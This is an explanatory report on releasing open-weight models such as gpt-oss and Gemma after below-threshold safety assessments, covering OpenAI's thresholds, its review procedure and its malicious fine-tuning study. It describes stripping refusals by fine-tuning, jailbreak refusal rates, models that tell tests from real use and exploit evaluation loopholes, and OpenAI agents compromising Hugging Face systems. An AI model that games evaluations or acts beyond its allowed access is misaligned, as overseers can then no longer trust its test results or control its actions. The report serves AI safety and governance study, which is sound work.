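# Open-weight releases justified by below-threshold safety assessments: gpt-oss, Gemma and Anthropic's refusal

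## Open weights, safety frameworks and the case for release below a threshold

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Most people use closed models, through services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and these models stay on machines their developers control. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offer both kinds. OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025, and Google DeepMind has published a family of open-weight models called Gemma since 2024. Both companies keep their strongest models closed.

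Both companies also publish a safety framework, a policy in which a developer names dangerous capabilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), sets thresholds for them and states what it will do when a model reaches one. They justify releasing weights by arguing that the models they release fall below those thresholds. Anthropic also has a safety framework but does not release the weights of its Claude models. People disagree about whether OpenAI and Google are following a rule that works or just approving their own products.

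### What a downloader gets

A language model consists of a fairly small program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting these numbers, which afterwards hold what the model has learned. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion of them and the smaller one 21 billion (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*). "Open-weight" is narrower than "open source", because a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data and code private. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, it kept the data and methods behind its most advanced models private (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

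When a developer offers a closed model through an API (an interface through which software sends requests to the developer's servers), it sees every request, can filter inputs and outputs, and can close the account of a customer it catches misusing the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has their own copy, which they can run offline and without filters. They can also examine its internals, change its behaviour by fine-tuning (further training on data or tasks of their choosing), and pass the altered copy on to others.

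Open-weight models often need only modest hardware. Jackson put the memory needed for the smaller gpt-oss model at 16GB, within reach of a consumer laptop. The smallest models in Google's *Gemma 4* release run offline on phones, and the largest fits on a single data-centre chip, or on a consumer graphics card in compressed form. Frontier open-weight models are much bigger. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that serving and fine-tuning those models takes substantial computing power and skill, which concentrates the misuse risk among well-resourced actors. But one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people without those skills to download.

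Hosted models are also vulnerable, since some developers let customers fine-tune them through the API. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections that way. It also cites one in which other researchers undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A developer that discovers the API attack can block it, but Meta could do nothing about the copies of Llama that people had already downloaded.

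### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. OpenAI concedes in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that, after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals or optimise them directly for harm, and that OpenAI could not then add mitigations or revoke access.

Tse and colleagues note that a developer cannot observe how people deploy downloaded weights, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to its source. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a hosted one. The developer can publish a corrected version, but, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains, it cannot ensure that existing copies receive the update, and someone who wants the uncorrected version will keep it. A hosting site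 can delete a download page, but this does not remove the copies people already have.

When Google launched Gemma 4 in April 2026, it counted over 400 million Gemma downloads and more than 100,000 variants. On 20 August, Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that downloads had passed one billion. There are fewer users than downloads, since the same person or server may download a file many times, but even a tiny fraction of a billion copies is more than any developer could recall.

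So an error in assessing an open model is more serious than the same error with a hosted one. If OpenAI underestimates a hosted model, it can tighten a filter the next day, but it cannot undo the mistake with an open one. Attackers then have years to find better tools and training methods for weights that OpenAI tested once.

### The releases

The main releases by the two companies, in order:

- GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI's last open-weight language model for about six years.
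- Gemma and Gemma 2 (2024) and Gemma 3 (2025), from Google DeepMind.
- gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (5 August 2025). OpenAI had postponed them indefinitely in July over safety concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.
- gpt-oss-safeguard (29 October 2025), in the same two sizes.
- Gemma 4 (April 2026), in four sizes. Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, added a fifth, built for laptops, on 3 June.

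gpt-oss-safeguard is a specialised tool. In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company describes it as a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss that reads a content policy written by the user and classifies text under it, so that a gaming forum, for example, could flag posts about cheating.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer general-purpose open-weight model since gpt-oss. Its list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026, which runs from GPT-5.6 through the GPT-6 series, contains no open weights. The evidence for the months before that is weaker. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on the company's forum, a user was still asking for a successor to gpt-oss after GPT-5.5 came out.

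### Safety frameworks, refusals and capabilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safety framework as a set of protocols, usually in if-then form, for what a developer will do when its systems reach predefined thresholds. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework and tracks three categories: biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. The relevant threshold for gpt-oss is "High", roughly the point at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework and its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A below-threshold assessment is a developer's finding that a model does not reach such a threshold.

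Some closed models have crossed these thresholds. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product, as High in biology. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards. That option mostly disappears with open weights, because the usual safeguards for a dangerous model (checking who the users are, filtering requests, watching for abuse) only work if people use the model through the developer. This is why below-threshold assessments matter so much for open releases.

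A developer can also train safeguards into the weights, chiefly by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. But the model's capabilities include what it can do once that training has been undone. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise the developers of earlier open-weight models for estimating harm only from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, since an attacker can modify that version.

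On Gryphon Free Response, a benchmark of long-form biology questions, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. A reader who saw only that score would have concluded that the model was harmless in this area. The OpenAI team then removed the refusals with an extra round of training that rewarded compliance, which brought refusal rates close to 0% and left general ability intact. With further training on biology as well, the model scored higher than human experts on the same questions.

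Developers still need a standard for judging capability results, such as absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses regardless of what else is available, while marginal risk is what its release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model could pose a high absolute risk but add almost no marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download.

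### The argument for conditional openness

Conditional openness is the position that developers may publish weights so long as the model stays below dangerous capability thresholds. Set out in steps, the case for it runs as follows:

1. Open weights spread the power to use, study and adapt AI, and the benefits that come with it, beyond a few companies and countries.
2. The severe risks of release come from specific capabilities, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon, and not from openness as such.
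3. A developer can test for those capabilities before release, including whatever an attacker could add by fine-tuning.
4. A model that stays below the threshold under such testing would give little extra help towards severe harm, even with its refusals gone.
5. The developer may therefore publish that model's weights, and should hold back those of a model that reaches the threshold.

Defenders of open weights often argue that safety rules concentrate power, because if only a handful of labs may hold capable models, universities, smaller firms and most countries cannot check those labs' power. Conditional openness responds to this argument by restricting only models that test as dangerous. The benefits it aims to protect are widely recognized. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with distributing power, reducing single points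 of failure and making safety research easier, but warns that they have greater potential for misuse. The economic benefits are less well documented. Özcan and colleagues found few studies specifically on open-weight AI and had to infer its value from research on open-source software.

The reply is only partial, however, because the strongest models stay with the labs, and if the thresholds stay fixed while models improve, a growing share of new models will exceed them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, and by six to seven months in cyber capability. Closed models already exceed some thresholds, so developers of the strongest open models will probably soon have to decide whether to release models above them. In 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications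 agency, took a similarly conditional view. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew.

The claim that danger comes from specific capabilities is mostly right for catastrophic harm, but it leaves out other harms. Tse and colleagues list problems that none of OpenAI's capability thresholds would cover, including synthetic images and text whose provenance labels anyone can strip, and flaws in a popular base model that spread to every application built on it. Conditional openness is an argument about severe harm, so someone who accepts it could still object to a release on these grounds.

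Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because release exposes it to every kind of attacker at once and leaves nothing to catch misuse afterwards. Testing a version with the safeguards already stripped out, as OpenAI did, addresses part of this worry, but not the number of attackers or the lack of a second chance after release. Their framework, written jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that itself publishes open weights, otherwise accepts the conditional approach in outline: full release for models whose risk stays acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, staged or restricted access for riskier ones, and no release above a red line.

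The argument depends mostly, though, on the premise that a developer can test for the dangerous capabilities, which holds only if the test is reliable and the tester honest. A later attacker may draw out capabilities that the testers did not. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a low score can mislead even a careful team. As for honesty, Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that outsiders had no way to verify whether a company had implemented its safety framework or whether the framework was effective. They gave the example of Meta, which had released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own framework. OpenAI did publish its assessment of gpt-oss, but its own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model fell short of High.

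## How the thresholds are defined and who decides a model is below them

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group applied version 2 of the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, when it concluded that gpt-oss was below the High threshold. That version still seems to be in force. OpenAI used its wording to classify GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although the company had said two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework.

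### The wording of High and Critical

Above High, OpenAI sets a second level, Critical, for capabilities that would open a new kind of route to severe harm with no real precedent. In the three tracked categories, the definitions are:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
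| Cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
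| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The High column leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI explains "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but it does not say how much help is "meaningful" or how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is, so two competent evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is High.

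The 2021 baseline in the biology definition is firmer because it predates ChatGPT, so a model can't be rated below High just because other chatbots already give similar help. This makes the biology threshold close to a measure of absolute risk. The cyber definition has no such date and refers only to "existing" bottlenecks, which presumably shrink as hackers adopt AI tools. The self-improvement definition is about OpenAI's own staff. It makes sense as a warning about the company's internal research, but it is a strange test for a model that OpenAI plans to release publicly.

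The thresholds also depend on what counts as severe harm. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its Tier 2 and Tier 3 thresholds for biology and cyber still repeat most of the wording of High and Critical, although the two definitions of harm differ by more than a factor of ten. If a model helped someone kill a hundred people in one incident, that would meet the newer definition but not clearly the one OpenAI applied to gpt-oss.

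### How other developers word the same idea

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels cover broadly similar ground: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) compares the CBRN criteria of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, along with guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The developers agree that the question is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model, but disagree about almost everything needed to measure it.

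OpenAI describes the person getting a model's help by knowledge (a novice), while Google refers to "medium resourced" actors. The two definitions would classify a well-funded group with no scientists and a biology graduate with little money differently. Even "novice" is ambiguous. Gupta and colleagues admitted people to the biology arm of their study only if they had passed at least one college-level course in the life sciences and had not finished a degree in the field. Someone who had just graduated was too expert for that study, but could plausibly still be a novice under OpenAI's definition.

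The baseline also differs between companies. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, whereas Meta's baseline, according to Gupta and colleagues, includes textbooks, the internet and existing AI. Under Meta's approach, each capable model that someone releases makes it harder for the next one to count as dangerous. A model could therefore count as dangerous at OpenAI but not at Meta, even if the two companies agreed on the facts.

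The frameworks also cover different weapons. Google's includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into a "research" category, which has no High threshold, arguing that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

Almost no framework specifies how reliably a model must help people succeed before it crosses a CBRN threshold. OpenAI's and Google's CBRN criteria don't distinguish between a model that helps one novice in fifty succeed and one that helps forty in fifty. Gupta and colleagues found an explicit reliability criterion for CBRN only in Amazon's framework. Most of these researchers worked at Amazon, so it is unsurprising that Amazon does well on their checklist, but the other frameworks do lack such a criterion.

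They also tried to put numbers on reliability, which proved difficult. For biology, they looked at 89 past plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters used one in 23 of these, or about 26%, so the team took a 26% estimated chance of deployment as one of its thresholds. None of the plots caused 100 casualties, the study's definition of a mass-casualty attack, so the team instead used the four with ten or more casualties and arrived at a threshold of 4%. These numbers are better than an adjective because other people can dispute them, but they are still partly arbitrary.

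The choice of measure can also decide the result. In a survey of earlier experiments, Gupta and colleagues list one in which AI models made novices about four times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer. In another, with 153 novices in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 gave no significant uplift on the main outcome and a modest benefit at intermediate steps. These results would probably count as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" if the concern is knowledge, but not if it is finished weapons. Under OpenAI's definition, the help must *enable* novices to create a threat, which seems to favour the stricter reading. However, pre-release tests usually measure knowledge and troubleshooting because laboratory trials are slow and expensive.

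### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI describes a procedure that runs from automated tests to the chief executive:

1. Staff run "scalable evaluations", automated tests that stand in for the dangerous capability. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical.
2. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders from different parts of the company.
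3. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) or a laboratory study.
4. If the model is High, staff write a Safeguards Report, and the group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.
5. The group makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, takes the final decision.

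The tests are meant to estimate what a capable attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore uses a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software. It also concedes that any one-off test gives only a lower bound on capability, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. This matters most for open weights, which OpenAI cannot recall.

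OpenAI says that the group's finding reflects both test scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how good the tests were. This is reasonable, because automated tests are crude, and a model may have memorised the answers or failed because of a software fault. But it also means that an outsider could not work out the verdict even with every score and the indicative thresholds, which OpenAI keeps private. When a model stays below those thresholds, the group may stop there without a deep dive.

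*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about version 2, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment, partly because it leaves open how sure the group has to be. It adds that OpenAI says very little in the framework about the evaluations themselves, so readers have to look for them in the reports on individual models. The criticism seems right for below-threshold findings in particular, because the procedure could produce either "We found no sign that the model is High" or "we are confident that the model is not High", which are very different claims.

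The group is not independent of OpenAI's leadership, which it advises and which appoints its members and chair for one-year terms. The chair makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can reject a recommendation or decide without the group, and OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". The main check above the chief executive is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review and reverse decisions. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the results. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants them and they are available.

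Outsiders see less of this than employees do. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each category and its reasoning for the release, redacted where it thinks necessary. It does not promise to publish the Capabilities Report or the group's deliberations. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published a model card with test results and the group's conclusion, and the separate study of worst-case risks.

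The people doing the underlying work may also have changed since then. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, the written procedure could stay the same while the expertise behind it declined, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

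### Why High works as a cut-off for open weights

OpenAI's cut-off for publishing model weights follows from what it requires of models above the High threshold. It has no rule against publishing the weights of those models.

Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework removed the low and medium levels and allowed the company to release High models with sufficient safeguards. This loosened the rule for hosted models but changed little for open ones, because most of those safeguards cannot be applied to them. The High threshold now separates the models OpenAI can release openly from those it can only host.

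To release a High model, OpenAI has to address every plausible known way that a malicious user could cause severe harm. It can argue that users cannot extract the capability (robustness), that it would catch them in time (usage monitoring), or that it has given access only to people it trusts. Only the robustness argument is available for open weights, and fine-tuning removes refusals, the most common safeguard of this kind.

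The safeguards OpenAI lists include removing dangerous material from the training data and making a model "unlearn" it afterwards, and the effects of both would remain in the published weights. In principle, then, a developer could publish a High model under these rules if it could show that such a safeguard is robust to an attacker's attempts to undo it. That would be hard to prove, and OpenAI did not try to do so for gpt-oss, arguing instead that the model was not High.

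For AI self-improvement, the conflict is more direct. The only safeguard OpenAI requires at High in this category is strong security, including strict limits on who can access the model, and publishing the weights would let anyone access it.

OpenAI's framework mentions releasing weights in three places. It gives fine-tuning as an example of how to adapt the tests when the weights will be public. It lists releasing weights as a change that can make an earlier assessment out of date, so the company cannot simply reuse the results for a hosted model. It also includes weight release among the access conditions OpenAI might vary between users, which suggests sharing weights with selected partners. According to a footnote, models that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils from one already found to be below High ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think they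 have become much more capable. That would cover a derivative such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI only partly followed the instruction to test gpt-oss with fine-tuning. According to the model card, it checked the ordinary version of the larger model against the indicative thresholds in all three categories, then trained adversarial versions for biology and cyber but not for self-improvement. The worst-case finding therefore covers only two of the three categories. This is probably a small omission, since a model well behind OpenAI's best in August 2025 was unlikely to transform the company's research.

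### How the closed models crossed the line

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology. Nineteen days later it released gpt-oss as below High. The two classifications are consistent because ChatGPT agent was a stronger system with more tools. On standard benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

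OpenAI's published wording leaves unclear what standard of proof it applied to gpt-oss. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out. For gpt-oss, the advisory group concluded that the model "did not reach" High. If the group meant that it had ruled out High capability, it applied the same caution to gpt-oss as to those other models. If it meant that the tests had not shown High capability, it held gpt-oss, whose release is irreversible, to a lower standard than models whose release can be reversed.

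The next High rating was in cyber. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that it was planning as though its new models could pose a High cyber risk, and was training them for defensive security work (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High in cyber. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. In about fourteen months, OpenAI's closed models went from no publicly declared High rating to Critical in one category.

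The evidence for the Critical finding was fairly concrete. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of writing exploits for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a second test from 20 recent ones, during which Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took over the host computer. This evidence matches the wording of the threshold much more closely than a knowledge test score matches "meaningful" help for a novice, which suggests that cyber thresholds are easier to apply than biological ones.

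An open release would have to do without the safeguards OpenAI uses for Astra. The model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to selected testers, set stricter rules for accounts it considered risky and ran classifiers to detect abuse. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, says the company monitors all of the model's external tool use for unauthorised actions.

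The Astra release also tested how closely OpenAI follows its own framework. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and in 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. No update seems to have appeared before Astra. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI itself decided that these requirements were good enough, though one could fairly argue that they were the Critical standard the rule called for. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its training practices, according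 to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

A developer that interpreted its rules as flexibly for an open-weight model would have to be right the first time, because it could not recall the weights. The pressure to interpret the rules flexibly is growing. As long as the High threshold stays where OpenAI set it in April 2025, any open-weight model the company releases has to be weaker in biology than a product it launched in July 2025 and weaker in cyber than one from February 2026, however much its closed models and its competitors' models have improved since.

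## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss under malicious fine-tuning

Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had to judge how dangerous a skilled stranger could make the model after downloading it. It did so with malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which a developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as it can and measures the result. Wallace and colleagues published the study on 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the weights, and later presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested only gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two gpt-oss models.

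### Why testing the released model is not enough

A test of the released version can miss dangerous skills. Refusals can hide skills the model already has, which is why gpt-oss-120b scored zero on the long-form biology questions, and further training can add new ones. Wallace and colleagues point out that the relevant skills are dual-use, so someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary science or network defence could unintentionally make it more dangerous.

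Other model families have the same problem. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 405 billion parameters in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. Removing the safeguards substantially increased dangerous capabilities, and the increase was greater in larger models. If that pattern holds, testing only the released version will become more misleading as open models get bigger.

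Few developers had gone further than such tests before gpt-oss. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that Meta and DeepSeek released open models without visibly considering what an attacker could turn them into. He thought OpenAI had found the right rule for an open release, provided that it would have withheld the model if the result had been worse.

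Outsiders cannot check that condition. In the original abstract, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" was limited. Neither statement specifies a result that would have made OpenAI withhold the weights.

Mowshowitz also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who praised the fine-tuning but said OpenAI had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models. According to Adler, the company broke the promise and later quietly removed it. If so, OpenAI tested gpt-oss more rigorously than its closed models, which at least makes sense for a release it could not reverse.

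### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget of at least a million dollars ("7 figures USD in GPU hours"). Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. The attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on a finished one.

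OpenAI's biology threshold is about novices, and a lone novice has none of these resources. The team also trained with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, which few outsiders could have matched in August 2025, and notes that a novice probably could not have assembled some of the biology data. But a capable group could give its fine-tuned model to novices, so it makes sense to simulate an expert attacker when testing against a threshold about novices.

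thezvi estimates that the original training run of gpt-oss-120b cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million in rented computing, which is a seven-figure sum like the assumed attacker's budget. The attacker may therefore have enough money to build the model and mainly lack the expertise and data. Assuming an attacker who could not build the model is still reasonable, because a group that could train its own gpt-oss would have little reason to download OpenAI's.

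More worryingly, the study omits well-resourced actors with no bad intentions. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and one of the study's outside reviewers, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and then publishes its own weights. OpenAI treated that case as out of scope. Such a company might have better biological data than OpenAI and would have a commercial reason to spend money on the model, so it is probably more likely to produce a more dangerous gpt-oss than a terrorist group with its own machine-learning team.

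### Training for biology

The team trained the model to stop refusing requests and kept this "anti-refusal" version as a separate comparison in its later experiments. This helps show whether a model fails to answer because it refuses or because it lacks the ability.

For biology, OpenAI then continued the training with a web browser and specialist data. In earlier work, OpenAI had found that browsing considerably raises scores on tests of biological risk, so it trained gpt-oss to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. The data came from public sets of biology questions, OpenAI's in-house sets and the browsing tasks the company had used to train Deep Research, its research assistant.

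Early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. To address this weakness, the team used o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, to plant errors in existing protocols, and gave gpt-oss extra training in finding them.

Wallace and colleagues describe the experiment only in general terms to avoid giving attackers instructions, and OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned models. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment exactly or see how much effort went into each part.

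### Biology results against human experts

OpenAI compared the models with expert baselines, the scores of human specialists on the same questions. An 80th-percentile baseline is a score that about four-fifths of the experts did not beat. For a consensus baseline, OpenAI scored the experts' most common answer to each question. This usually scores higher than a typical expert because individual mistakes cancel out.

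The table combines the baselines in the study with those that OpenAI gives in the model card.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Did fine-tuned gpt-oss pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Yes |
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems | 40% (average) | Yes |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about things specialists learn from practice or from each other | 63% (80th percentile) | Yes |
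| Tacit knowledge | As above | 80% (consensus) | No |
| ProtocolQA | Short written answers on how to fix an error in a published protocol | 42% (median) | No |
| ProtocolQA | As above | 54% (consensus) | No |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answers about errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | No |

The model did well when it had to supply information or choose from a list, and badly when it had to work out for itself why an experiment had failed. This held even after the extra training on flawed protocols. Refusals are unlikely to have caused the low scores, since OpenAI checked that the model never refused on ProtocolQA.

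OpenAI built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, to avoid a weakness of ProtocolQA, whose protocols are public and might have been in a model's training data. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then added realistic mistakes. gpt-oss failed both tests, which is better evidence than either failure alone. OpenAI still lists both among its biology tests for GPT-5.5 Instant, a later closed model.

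The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other biology tests in OpenAI's main set. Wallace and colleagues report that the worst-case versions performed about as well as o3 on average in four automated tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual red-teaming, and on the whole it found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3. The abstract's statement that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 is therefore fair for OpenAI's own tests but too strong for the automated tests run with SecureBio.

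### How much the comparison with o3 proves

OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, so if the fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it is below High too. The reasoning is sound, but any error in the rating of o3 carries over to gpt-oss.

o3 was not far below the line. METR describes it as close to OpenAI's High threshold and notes that it had passed the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. It also fell short on the new TroubleshootingBench. So o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss seem to have passed and failed the same baselines, and the below-High finding for both depends heavily on how well they debug protocols. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it reflects real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, replying that the test gave a unique safety signal.

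There is a good argument for giving this skill so much weight. Experiments often fail, and a novice who cannot tell why is stuck if the model cannot diagnose the failure either, however much information it provides about the subject.

OpenAI's definition of High is about meaningful help to novices and does not mention matching experts. A model that debugs worse than a typical PhD scientist may still be much better than nothing for someone with no scientist to ask. A score below the expert baseline is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though a score above it would be strong evidence of danger. Testing novices with and without the model would measure this help more directly, but the gpt-oss study did not include such a trial.

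Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reached a similar view in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results* (2025). He was fairly happy with the tests but did not think they ruled out High capability. He estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in retrospect meet the biology threshold, and a 35% chance for o3. He also thought OpenAI had put low to moderate effort into drawing out the model's biological abilities, since it had not done much new research on how to do this.

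These are one person's estimates, and Greenblatt still tentatively supported the release. But a 25% chance fits much better with reading OpenAI's finding as a failure to show High capability than as ruling it out.

The tests could also overstate the danger. A commenter with laboratory experience replied to Greenblatt that much of the relevant skill is physical, such as holding a pipette without contaminating the sample, and is hard to describe in writing or measure. A chatbot may give excellent written answers and still not enable a novice to do the work. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores leave out the model's tendency to make things up, which would hurt novices most because they are the least able to notice. The commenter concluded that nobody knew how much biological risk these models pose, which seems right.

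### Training for cyberattacks

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or cracks a code to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. These came from high-school, collegiate and uncategorised sets, and the team kept the professional challenges for the final test. The model had a command line with standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

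After the training, gpt-oss scored only slightly higher on the professional challenges, and the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI puts the fine-tuned model 3 percentage points below o3.

The team argues convincingly that removing refusals and adding the browser, which produced most of the improvement in biology, didn't help here. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these cyber tests. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools and giving up too early on approaches that could have worked. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on similar general tasks, so a few hundred puzzles were unlikely to fix these problems.

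Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and had it generate several possible next steps and pick the best. None of the methods they tried added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

The harder test used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to carry out a whole operation. In one, the model had to break into an online shop by combining several weaknesses and moving between machines. OpenAI rated four ranges easy and one medium. Every model it tested, including o3, scored 0% unaided.

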